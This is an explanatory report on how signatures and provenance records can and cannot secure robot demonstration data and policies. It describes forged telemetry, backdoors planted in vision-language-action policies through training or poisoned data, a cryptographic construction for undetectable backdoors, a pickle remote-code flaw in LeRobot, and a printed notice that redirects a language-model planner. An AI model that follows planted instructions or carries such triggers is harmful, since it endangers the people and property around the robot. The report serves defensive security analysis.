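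The timestamps need to be accurate too. At 30 frames per second, an arm moving at half a meter per second travels about 17 cm in ten frames, so a policy trained on video that was ten frames late could close its gripper in the wrong place. A protected clock does not fully solve this. Luo and Suh, at Cornell University, found that a robotic vehicle's timestamps can be wrong if something interrupts the processor between reading the sensor and reading the clock. This caused significant errors in the vehicles' estimates of their own position.

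### What ROS 2 security authenticates

Many research and industrial robots use ROS 2, a set of open-source software in which separate programs exchange messages such as camera images and joint readings. By default, any program on the network can join. A set of tools called SROS 2 turns on the security features of the underlying messaging system. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, describe how they work:

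1. A certificate authority for the robot gives each participant a certificate.
2. Before two participants communicate, each proves that it holds the private key for its certificate by answering a random challenge.
3. The two agree on a shared secret. According to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), the keys for their messages come from this secret.
4. A permissions file limits which messages each participant may send or receive.
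5. The sender encrypts each message and adds an authentication code, which the recipient checks with the shared key.

The recipient can then be confident that an approved participant sent the message and that nobody changed it on the network. Several programs can share one set of credentials, so the recipient may know which robot sent the message but not which program.

These checks protect a running robot but are little help to someone who downloads a dataset a year later. A recording program normally saves the messages' contents but not their authentication codes. Even if it saved the codes, they would prove little to an outsider, because the recipient has the same key as the sender and could have computed them. A digital signature avoids this problem because only the sender has the private key.

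Much of the LeRobot data is also recorded without SROS 2. In Hugging Face's sample command for the inexpensive SO-101 arm, the recording computer reads the arm directly over USB.

### False telemetry from a Franka arm

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) reports 200 trials of a pick-and-place task on a Franka Emika arm, a common research robot, 100 with SROS 2 and 100 without it. In every trial, the arm did something other than its task while the monitoring screen showed the task proceeding normally. SROS 2 worked as designed, but the false readings replaced the real ones before SROS 2 protected the messages, so it authenticated them like any others.

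Shen and colleagues also tried four statistical checks on the false readings. The checks caught between 0% and 13% of them, and the best was a small model trained on genuine recordings. Three of the four caught most of the cruder forgeries in the study, so they may still be useful against a careless forger.

The study covered one arm and one task, and the person monitoring the robot had no independent sensor to check it. Shen and colleagues forged only a final camera image because they considered it impractical to forge live video from several cameras at once. Someone preparing a false dataset does not have to work in real time, so consistent video from several cameras should reassure a curator less than it would a live operator.

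They reported the problem to the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged it. They conclude that a trusted component at the sensor should sign each measurement when it is taken and include a counter that only increases. This would stop other software on the robot from inventing readings or reusing old ones. They did not build this component.

The extra data would be small. If each motor in a six-joint arm signed 30 readings per second, a 20-second episode would have 3,600 signatures. At 64 bytes each, they would take about 230 kB, compared with about 4 MB for the video in the earlier example. Inexpensive motors would need new electronics to sign their readings, which is a bigger obstacle than the added data.

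Signed joint readings are also vulnerable to an attack similar to filming a screen. Someone could unscrew a motor from the arm and turn it by hand, and its sensor would sign genuine readings of a movement that the arm never made.

### Checking the motion itself

Attestation methods for robots and other devices have mostly checked whether a program's code is unchanged. *OAT* (2018) gives the example of a robot arm with intact code that moves wrongly because of false sensor input. The arm reports success, and the remote controller may then signal other arms to continue the work. OAT therefore also attests to the steps the program took and the data it used.

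*TAT* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this does not adequately verify what the arm physically did. It proposes a property called Trajectory Integrity, which holds if the arm's motion follows its intended path. The system describes a task as a graph of motion events and their timing, then verifies the actual movement using a record of those events and joint measurements.

On an open-source robot arm, the prototype used at most 2.30% more memory and 0.14% more time. Yao and colleagues also altered various motion settings and report that the system effectively attested to the trajectory.

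A factory robot's program specifies an intended path, but a demonstration usually has none, because people may pick up the same cube in different ways. In teleoperation, though, the leader arm's movement could serve as the follower's intended path. A verifier could then detect false follower readings if the leader's readings were genuine.

A signed log from another kind of sensor, such as a power meter, could give a curator a further check, because a forger would have to make the log agree with the joint readings. In *Fingerprinting Movements of Industrial Robots for Replay Attack Detection*, Pu, He and colleagues (2022) use a robot's power consumption to detect old movement data passed off as current.

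### A log that reveals later changes

Once a robot has recorded something, a hash chain like the one FrameProv uses for video frames can reveal later edits. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, uses one for a robot's record of its surroundings, such as "the cup is in the cabinet". Each fact can refer to the observation behind it, with a time and a confidence score. The hash of record i is

```
hᵢ = SHA-256( version ‖ i ‖ hᵢ₋₁ ‖ updateᵢ )
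```

Li tested the log on 50 frames from each of 103 simulated episodes of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In separate tests on each episode, Li changed one record, deleted one from the middle, swapped two adjacent records and duplicated one. The log revealed all 412 edits and took up 1.72% more space than a plain file, which revealed none because it had no integrity check. This test is useful for finding programming errors, but any correct hash chain should pass it.

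The hash chain has no secret key, so it does not show who wrote the log, and an attacker could replace the whole log. An attacker could also cut off the end, perhaps to hide the robot dropping an object. Signing the last hash together with the number of records, as FrameProv does with frames, would prevent both.

A reading that is false when it enters the log stays there with a valid hash. The prototype is also slow, because it checks the entire chain before adding each record. Writing 500 records took 52 seconds, while a robot recording 30 per second would produce that many in 17. Li lists the speed as something to fix and has not yet tested the log on a physical robot.

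### True recordings of bad demonstrations

Suppose the task is "Put the mug on the table", and a contributor repeatedly leaves the mug with a third of its base over the edge, where it stays until each episode ends. The video, joint readings, commands and times are all genuine, and the label is correct. Perfect sensors would sign every part of the recording, but a policy trained on it could still learn a dangerous habit. The signatures don't show whether the contributor did this deliberately or just has a small table.

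*AuthGuard-R* (2026) makes the related point that signed instructions for robots controlled by a language model may be unsafe or badly written. It proposes combining signatures with narrow rules for those instructions and an independent safety mechanism.

A curator of robot data could similarly write down what counts as a good demonstration, for example that the mug's whole base must be on the table. Someone other than the contributor could then watch a random sample of episodes. In the earlier invented example, where 12 of 50 episodes were bad, a reviewer who watched five would miss all 12 about 24% of the time, and watching ten would reduce that to about 5%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes a bad episode, but a gripper that opens early only near red mugs could look like ordinary clumsiness.

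Failed demonstrations, like those in Rollout then Recycle, can be useful if their labels are correct. If someone labels a failure as a success, the recording becomes false, but comparing the label with the video may reveal the error. A careless but successful demonstration is harder to find because the recording contains no contradictions.

### Labels added after recording

People often label robot data long after recording it, and increasingly use AI models to label it. Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline* describes a tool that uses a vision-language model to divide each recorded episode into smaller steps. The tool can also write plans, rephrase the task, and add questions and answers about the images.

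The tool writes these labels into the same Parquet files as the joint readings, so the contributor's signature over those files no longer matches. If the user uploads the result without choosing a new repository, it goes back to the original one. Similarly, Hugging Face's *Using Dataset Tools* explains that deleting episodes with the company's dataset editor changes the original dataset unless the user specifies a new one.

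The contributor could sign the files again, but would then be vouching for a model's descriptions, which are often wrong. Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026) reports a test of the labeling tool on 100 episodes that people had divided into 743 steps. The tool scored 0.197 out of 1 for finding the same steps. When a step matched, its label agreed with the human one 61% of the time. The combined score for boundaries and labels was 0.121.

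Whoever adds the labels should therefore sign them separately. A signed label record could look like this:

```
episode:    digest of its video, joint readings and commands
label:      "pick up the kettle", from 6.2 s to 13.0 s
made by:    name and digest of the model, digest of its prompt
settings:   software version, camera used, frames per second
signature:  Sign(annotator's key, all of the above)
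```

The episode digest must leave out the label columns so that adding or correcting a label doesn't change the digest. A trainer could then keep the contributor's signature on the motion and choose whose labels to use. If an annotator proved unreliable, the trainer could discard that annotator's labels and keep the demonstrations. Replacing the labels is cheap, since Hugging Face spent about $1.20 on computing to label 100 episodes of 30 seconds each.

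Success labels need the same treatment when a reviewer or a model adds them later. Training software can also change labels. For example, OpenTau can replace a task description with a randomly chosen alternative each time it loads a frame, so the signed training record should include the list of alternatives.

### Simulated episodes

A simulated episode has no physical camera or motor to sign it, so the publisher can instead sign everything that produced it, including the simulator's version and settings, the robot and object models, the task definition, the random seed, the starting state and the commands. The record should also include the digest of the policy checkpoint if a policy controlled the robot. A person who controlled the robot can sign the commands they gave.

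For the humanoid episodes in the tests, Li recorded the exact revision of NVIDIA's dataset and the SHA-256 digest of each source file. For a set of household tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, Li recorded the digest of each task definition. These values identify the inputs, but they do not show that a simulator produced the recorded motion.

A verifier can check that by running the simulation again, which is impossible with a real recording. The verifier loads the signed starting state, sends the same commands and compares the resulting joint positions and images. As with repeated training runs, rounding may prevent an exact match, and a tiny difference can grow when objects collide. The publisher could make the check easier by saving the simulator's full state once per second. The verifier would then rerun one-second pieces and allow a small error in each.

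A successful rerun shows that the recording follows from the simulator's rules, but those rules may be wrong. If someone set the friction too high, the simulated gripper could hold a wet glass that a real one would drop, and every rerun would reproduce that result.

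## What can a valid signature not show about how a policy behaves?

Suppose a robot owner has valid signatures for every demonstration, training record and checkpoint behind a policy. The signatures show where the policy came from, but not what it will do when a red mug appears on the table. A policy can pass every signature check and still cause harm in three ways.

| How the harm arises | Example | What the signature correctly shows |
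|---|---|---|
| The signer is malicious | A lab trains a backdoor into a policy and signs it | The lab released these files |
| The signer is honest, but someone poisoned the training data | A contributor's demonstrations teach the policy to drop mugs | The lab released these files |
| The policy is sound, but its inputs, software or use change after verification | An intruder takes over the server that runs the policy | The files were intact when the owner checked them |

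In each case, the owner sees the same success message as they would for a good policy. A policy can also cause harm without an attacker, for example when it learns from genuine but careless demonstrations.

### A backdoor that normal tests miss

*BadVLA* (2025) shows what a malicious trainer can do to the open policy OpenVLA. It used four sets of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a common robotics benchmark, and three triggers: a block of pixels added to the image, a red mug and a red stick.

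The policy with the stick trigger still completed 93.3% of the tasks in the LIBERO-10 set when no stick was in view. With the stick in view, the attack succeeded in up to 98.3% of trials, depending on the task set. A lab could run LIBERO-10 on this policy and truthfully sign the 93.3% score.

"Attack success" can mean that a robot fails its task, stops moving, or carries out a sequence the attacker chose. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such policies, distinguishes these outcomes and counts BadVLA among the attacks that make the robot fail its task. For its own attack, *AttackVLA* trained one policy to throw fried chicken in the rubbish when the triggers appeared, and another to put it on a plate.

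Robots also fail without a backdoor. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), OpenVLA trained only on clean data failed an average of 32.3% of its tasks with the trigger in view, and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version, failed 5.8%. An investigator who suspects a backdoor therefore needs to test a clean policy under the same conditions. A robot repeatedly making one specific mistake is stronger evidence of a backdoor than ordinary failures are.

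### Honest trainers and poisoned demonstrations

BadVLA assumes an attacker who controls the training procedure. The evidence is less direct for a contributor who uploads bad demonstrations and controls only the data.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, an attacker poisoned 1% of the demonstrations. When the trigger was present, the robot did what the attacker wanted in 75.3% to 80.3% of trials on average, depending on the type of policy. But the attacker also changed the training updates so that the many clean demonstrations wouldn't outweigh the few poisoned ones. An honest trainer wouldn't do this, so an attacker who could only upload data would probably succeed less often with the same 1%.

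*State Backdoor* (2026) is closer to an honest trainer's situation because it relies on poisoned data. It places the trigger in the robot arm's state, so a curator checking the video for strange objects would find none. The tests covered five open policies, including ACT, SmolVLA and π₀, and five real tasks with 100 recordings each. One in ten recordings was poisoned, which is about five minutes of data per task at 30 seconds per recording.

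Another study, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), trained SmolVLA on two LeRobot datasets from SO-100 arms. Its backdoors respond to a trigger unless a second signal suppresses them. Such backdoors could be harder to confirm, because an investigator might show the robot the right trigger and still see normal behavior if the second signal is present.

The share of poisoned data matters because robot developers train on datasets of very different sizes. The table applies the shares from these studies to one dataset of 50 episodes and to the invented collection of 400 such datasets.

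| Poisoned share | Study | Episodes out of 50 | Episodes out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack | Less than 1 | 200 |
| 4% | AttackVLA | 2 | 800 |
| 10% | State Backdoor | 5 | 2,000 |
| 20% | When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off | 10 | 4,000 |

Someone who fine-tunes a policy on one downloaded dataset is an easy target, because a handful of bad episodes is enough to reach these shares. In the large collection, an attacker would need to poison the equivalent of four whole datasets to reach 1%. The 12 bad episodes in the invented example are a far smaller share than any of these studies used, so the studies don't show whether such a small share would be enough.

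### Backdoors that no test can find

A malicious trainer may be able to hide a backdoor from any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and co-authors proved two results of this kind. Both assume that the attacker trains the model and that standard cryptography is secure, for example that nobody can forge a digital signature.

Their first result concerns an inspector who can run the model but cannot look inside it. The attacker takes a normal model M and adds a signature check:

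```
M′(x) = the attacker's output,  if x contains a valid signature
M′(x) = M(x),                   otherwise
```

An inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Even millions of tests would almost certainly miss such an input, but an attacker with the private key can make a new trigger at any time. Signature schemes can therefore be used to hide a backdoor in a checkpoint as well as to protect the checkpoint from tampering.

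The construction works for any model, so in principle it applies to robot policies, but camera noise would probably corrupt a signature hidden in an image. An attacker might find it easier to hide one in the written instruction.

The second result is stronger but applies to fewer models. An inspector who can see the weights and all the training data still cannot detect the backdoor. The proof covers methods that learn over "random features", where the trainer fixes a large set of random calculations and learns only how to combine their results. The attacker uses the prescribed program and data but secretly chooses the random numbers. Modern robot policies don't usually learn over random features, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

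Still, a signed training record could list the correct digest for every dataset and program even if the trainer hid a backdoor in the random numbers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) should prevent this particular attack if the training program generates its random numbers inside the TEE and the trainer cannot influence them.

#### A reply for poisoned data

An attacker who can only poison data is more limited. The backdoor relies on a hidden rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If the attacker installs this rule only through the labels of training examples, the training process has to learn it from those examples, so a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training (Kaneko, 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*).

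The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a harder rule, because a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard to train into the policy. The defender's copy of the rule is also about as accurate as the backdoor. If the backdoor gives the wrong response to at most 5% of triggers and at most 5% of normal inputs, the copy misclassifies at most 5% of inputs overall.

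Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a secret rule that depended on a single hidden position in the input, the defender became better at reconstructing the rule as the attacker's success rate rose. For another rule, based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The proof assumes the defender can inspect the whole model and already has representative examples of the trigger. It doesn't show how to detect or remove a backdoor. For robots, the result would be most useful after an incident. If signed records led investigators to the 12 bad episodes in the invented example, they would have the same examples as the attacker and could try to reconstruct the trigger from them. Nobody appears to have tried this with a robot policy.

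Kaneko's result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who hid a backdoor this way, and Christiano and colleagues (2025), who showed that some backdoors are impossible to defend against if the attacker can freely choose the model's function. So anyone who can change the weights before signing, including the trainer, has better ways to hide a backdoor than a contributor does. For a robot owner, the identity and security of the lab that signed the checkpoint matter more than those of any one contributor.

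### A flaw in LeRobot's policy server

An intruder can take control of a sound policy even after its owner has verified it, especially if the policy runs on a remote server. In LeRobot versions up to 0.5.1, the server and the robot's computer both accepted pickle, a Python data format that can also carry commands.

The US standards agency NIST lists the flaw in its public database as CVE-2026-25874. The connection had no login or encryption, so anyone who could reach the policy server over the network could run commands on it. The robot's own computer had the same weakness. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026).

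An intruder on the server could change the weights in memory or replace the movements, and rechecking the checkpoint's OMS signature would not reveal it. Signing LeRobot would not have helped either, because the flaw was in the genuine releases.

Automatic code checking could have caught the flaw, but SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874* reports that the code had comments exempting the lines that loaded pickle data from checks by Bandit, a security checker for Python. Hugging Face had itself developed a safer format, safetensors, for sharing model weights without pickle.

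It is unclear whether Hugging Face has fixed the flaw:

- The flaw became public on February 27, 2026, according to MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), which links to a proposed fix. SecureLayer7 explains that the fix replaces pickle with safetensors and JSON, neither of which can carry commands.
- The security company VulnCheck wrote in its advisory on the flaw that version 0.6.0 would contain a fix.
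- Hugging Face announced version 0.6.0 on July 7, but Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) does not mention the flaw.
- On July 16, OSV still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version and gave no fixed version. NIST's description has had the same limit since April, before version 0.6.0 came out, so it is not evidence that the new version is safe.

A robot owner can check an installed copy with one command:

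```
grep -rn "pickle.loads" path/to/lerobot/async_inference
```

If the command finds this function in the server or the robot client, the owner should assume the flaw is still there. SecureLayer7's account of the fix doesn't mention a login for the connection, so even with the new format, an intruder on the network might be able to send false camera images or movements. Owners should therefore keep the server on a private network and add their own encryption and login.

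### A printed notice that changes the task

An attacker can also mislead a robot without breaking into any computer. *AuthGuard-R* gives the example of a hospital robot ordered to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a printed notice saying that the station is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the robot's actions treats the notice as a new order. The robot drives safely to the wrong station, with all its software unchanged.

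The study ran 240 attacks of this general kind on two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed the attacker's change in 109 of them. The proposed defense is to sign the order itself and have a separate program compare each planned action with it, so text from the camera cannot change the destination. This program rejected all 109 unauthorized actions.

These results are preliminary and come from planners tested without a simulator or a physical robot. The program also depends on the robot's perception, so if the robot mistakes Station 103 for Station 101, its actions would appear to match the order. Policies trained on demonstrations work differently from these planners, so the 109 out of 240 figure doesn't apply to them. However, many of them also take written instructions, which a signature on the checkpoint doesn't cover.

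The owner can cause a similar problem by accident. Moving a camera or putting the robot in a darker room changes the policy's inputs, and a policy that worked well in the lab may fail. LIBERO-plus, a benchmark in LeRobot 0.6.0, tests for this with about 10,000 variations of the LIBERO tasks, including different lighting, camera positions and wording.

### Signing a test result

Since a checkpoint's signature shows little about behavior, a lab could also sign its test results, as in the property claims CoSAI describes. For a robot policy, the claim should include the checkpoint's root digest, the digests of the test program and scenes, the random seeds, the definition of success and the outcome of every trial. Otherwise, a reported 46 successes in 50 trials could come from another version of the policy or an easier test.

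The user still has to trust the lab to report the score honestly. Running the test in a TEE could remove much of that need:

1. A program in the TEE hashes the checkpoint and the test scenes.
2. It runs the policy in a simulator and counts the successes.
3. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the program, the hashes and the score.

A user who trusts the chip maker can then conclude that this program tested this checkpoint and produced this score. If the policy or the simulator runs on a GPU, the TEE has to cover the GPU too, as with training.

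This works much less well for tests on a physical robot. The program in the TEE would receive video and joint readings from outside, and these could be false. Someone also has to decide whether the robot stacked the cube.

A lab could also run a genuine test many times and publish only the best result. A policy that succeeds in 80% of trials has about a 2% chance of succeeding in at least 46 of 50 trials. If the lab ran the whole 50-trial test 50 times with different random seeds, it would have about a 61% chance of getting at least one such score. The hardware's signature on that result would still be valid. To prevent this, the lab could announce each test in a public log before running it, or let an outsider choose the seeds.

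#### The chance of missing a trigger

Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears independently in 1 of every 10,000 trials, and the policy always misbehaves when it does. The chance that n trials all miss it is

```
P(miss) = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ
```

For n = 1,000 trials, the probability of missing the backdoor is about 0.90. A lab could therefore run all 1,000, see no harmful behavior and sign an honest report on a policy that contains the backdoor.

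| Number of trials | Chance of missing the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

At one minute per trial, 30,000 trials on a physical robot would take about three weeks of continuous work. Simulation is faster, but the trigger may be an object or a lighting condition that the simulator doesn't include.

A company with 200 robots that each do 500 tasks a day would encounter the trigger about ten times a day. A test of 1,000 trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. The company could still have as many as about 300 failures a day.

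The calculation also understates the risk from attackers, because it holds only if the trigger is as likely to appear in the lab as in use. If the trigger is a red mug and the lab has none, no number of trials there will reveal it. An attacker who knows the public test scenes can choose a trigger that isn't in them, then place it in front of the robot whenever they like.

Testers are more likely to find problems if they vary the objects, colors, instructions and starting positions instead of repeating the same scene. But a signed result supports claims only about conditions similar to those tested.

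### Why signing is still worthwhile

CoSAI states that signing "does not inherently guarantee model performance, fairness, or robustness", because these depend on the training process and data. It tells developers to also test, validate and document their models. It still recommends signing, for several reasons that don't depend on the signature showing how a model behaves.

Signing prevents others, such as a hub or a redistributor, from replacing a lab's policy undetected. If the lab signs everything it publishes and users reject unsigned files, an impostor also cannot pass off a policy as the lab's. An attacker who wants to release a harmful policy under the lab's name then has to steal a key, take over a login or work inside the lab. This is an improvement over a hub where one stolen access token is enough.

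Signing also makes the publisher accountable. If a signed policy turns out to have a backdoor, the lab that signed it cannot easily deny releasing it, and users can stop trusting the lab's other policies. This matters most for an established lab, which has customers to lose.

A signature can help a lab show that it did not release an altered copy of its policy. But if the lab released the harmful policy itself, perhaps after careless checks on its data, the signature is evidence against the lab. CoSAI therefore overstates the protection when it writes that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability.

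A lab that planted a backdoor in its policy could claim that a contributor had poisoned its data. A signed training record would help investigators test this claim. They could retrain the policy several times on the listed data, if copies still exist. If the backdoor never reappeared, they would have reason to suspect the lab, or someone who had access to the weights before signing. If it did reappear, they could look for the responsible dataset.

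Signing speeds up a recall. The lab can publish a signed notice with the digest of the faulty checkpoint, and each robot can compare it with the digest of its own checkpoint. This identifies unmodified copies even if a reseller has renamed the policy. It doesn't identify fine-tuned or compressed copies. Their owners need the signed records of how those copies were made to trace them to the faulty checkpoint.

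The robot also has to receive the notice. An intruder who controls its network connection could block the notice and keep the faulty policy running. The owner could require a fresh, signed recall list every day and stop the robot if none arrives, but an ordinary internet outage would then stop it too. Stopping may be acceptable for a robot that stacks boxes, but one that helps someone out of bed would need a safe way to keep working.
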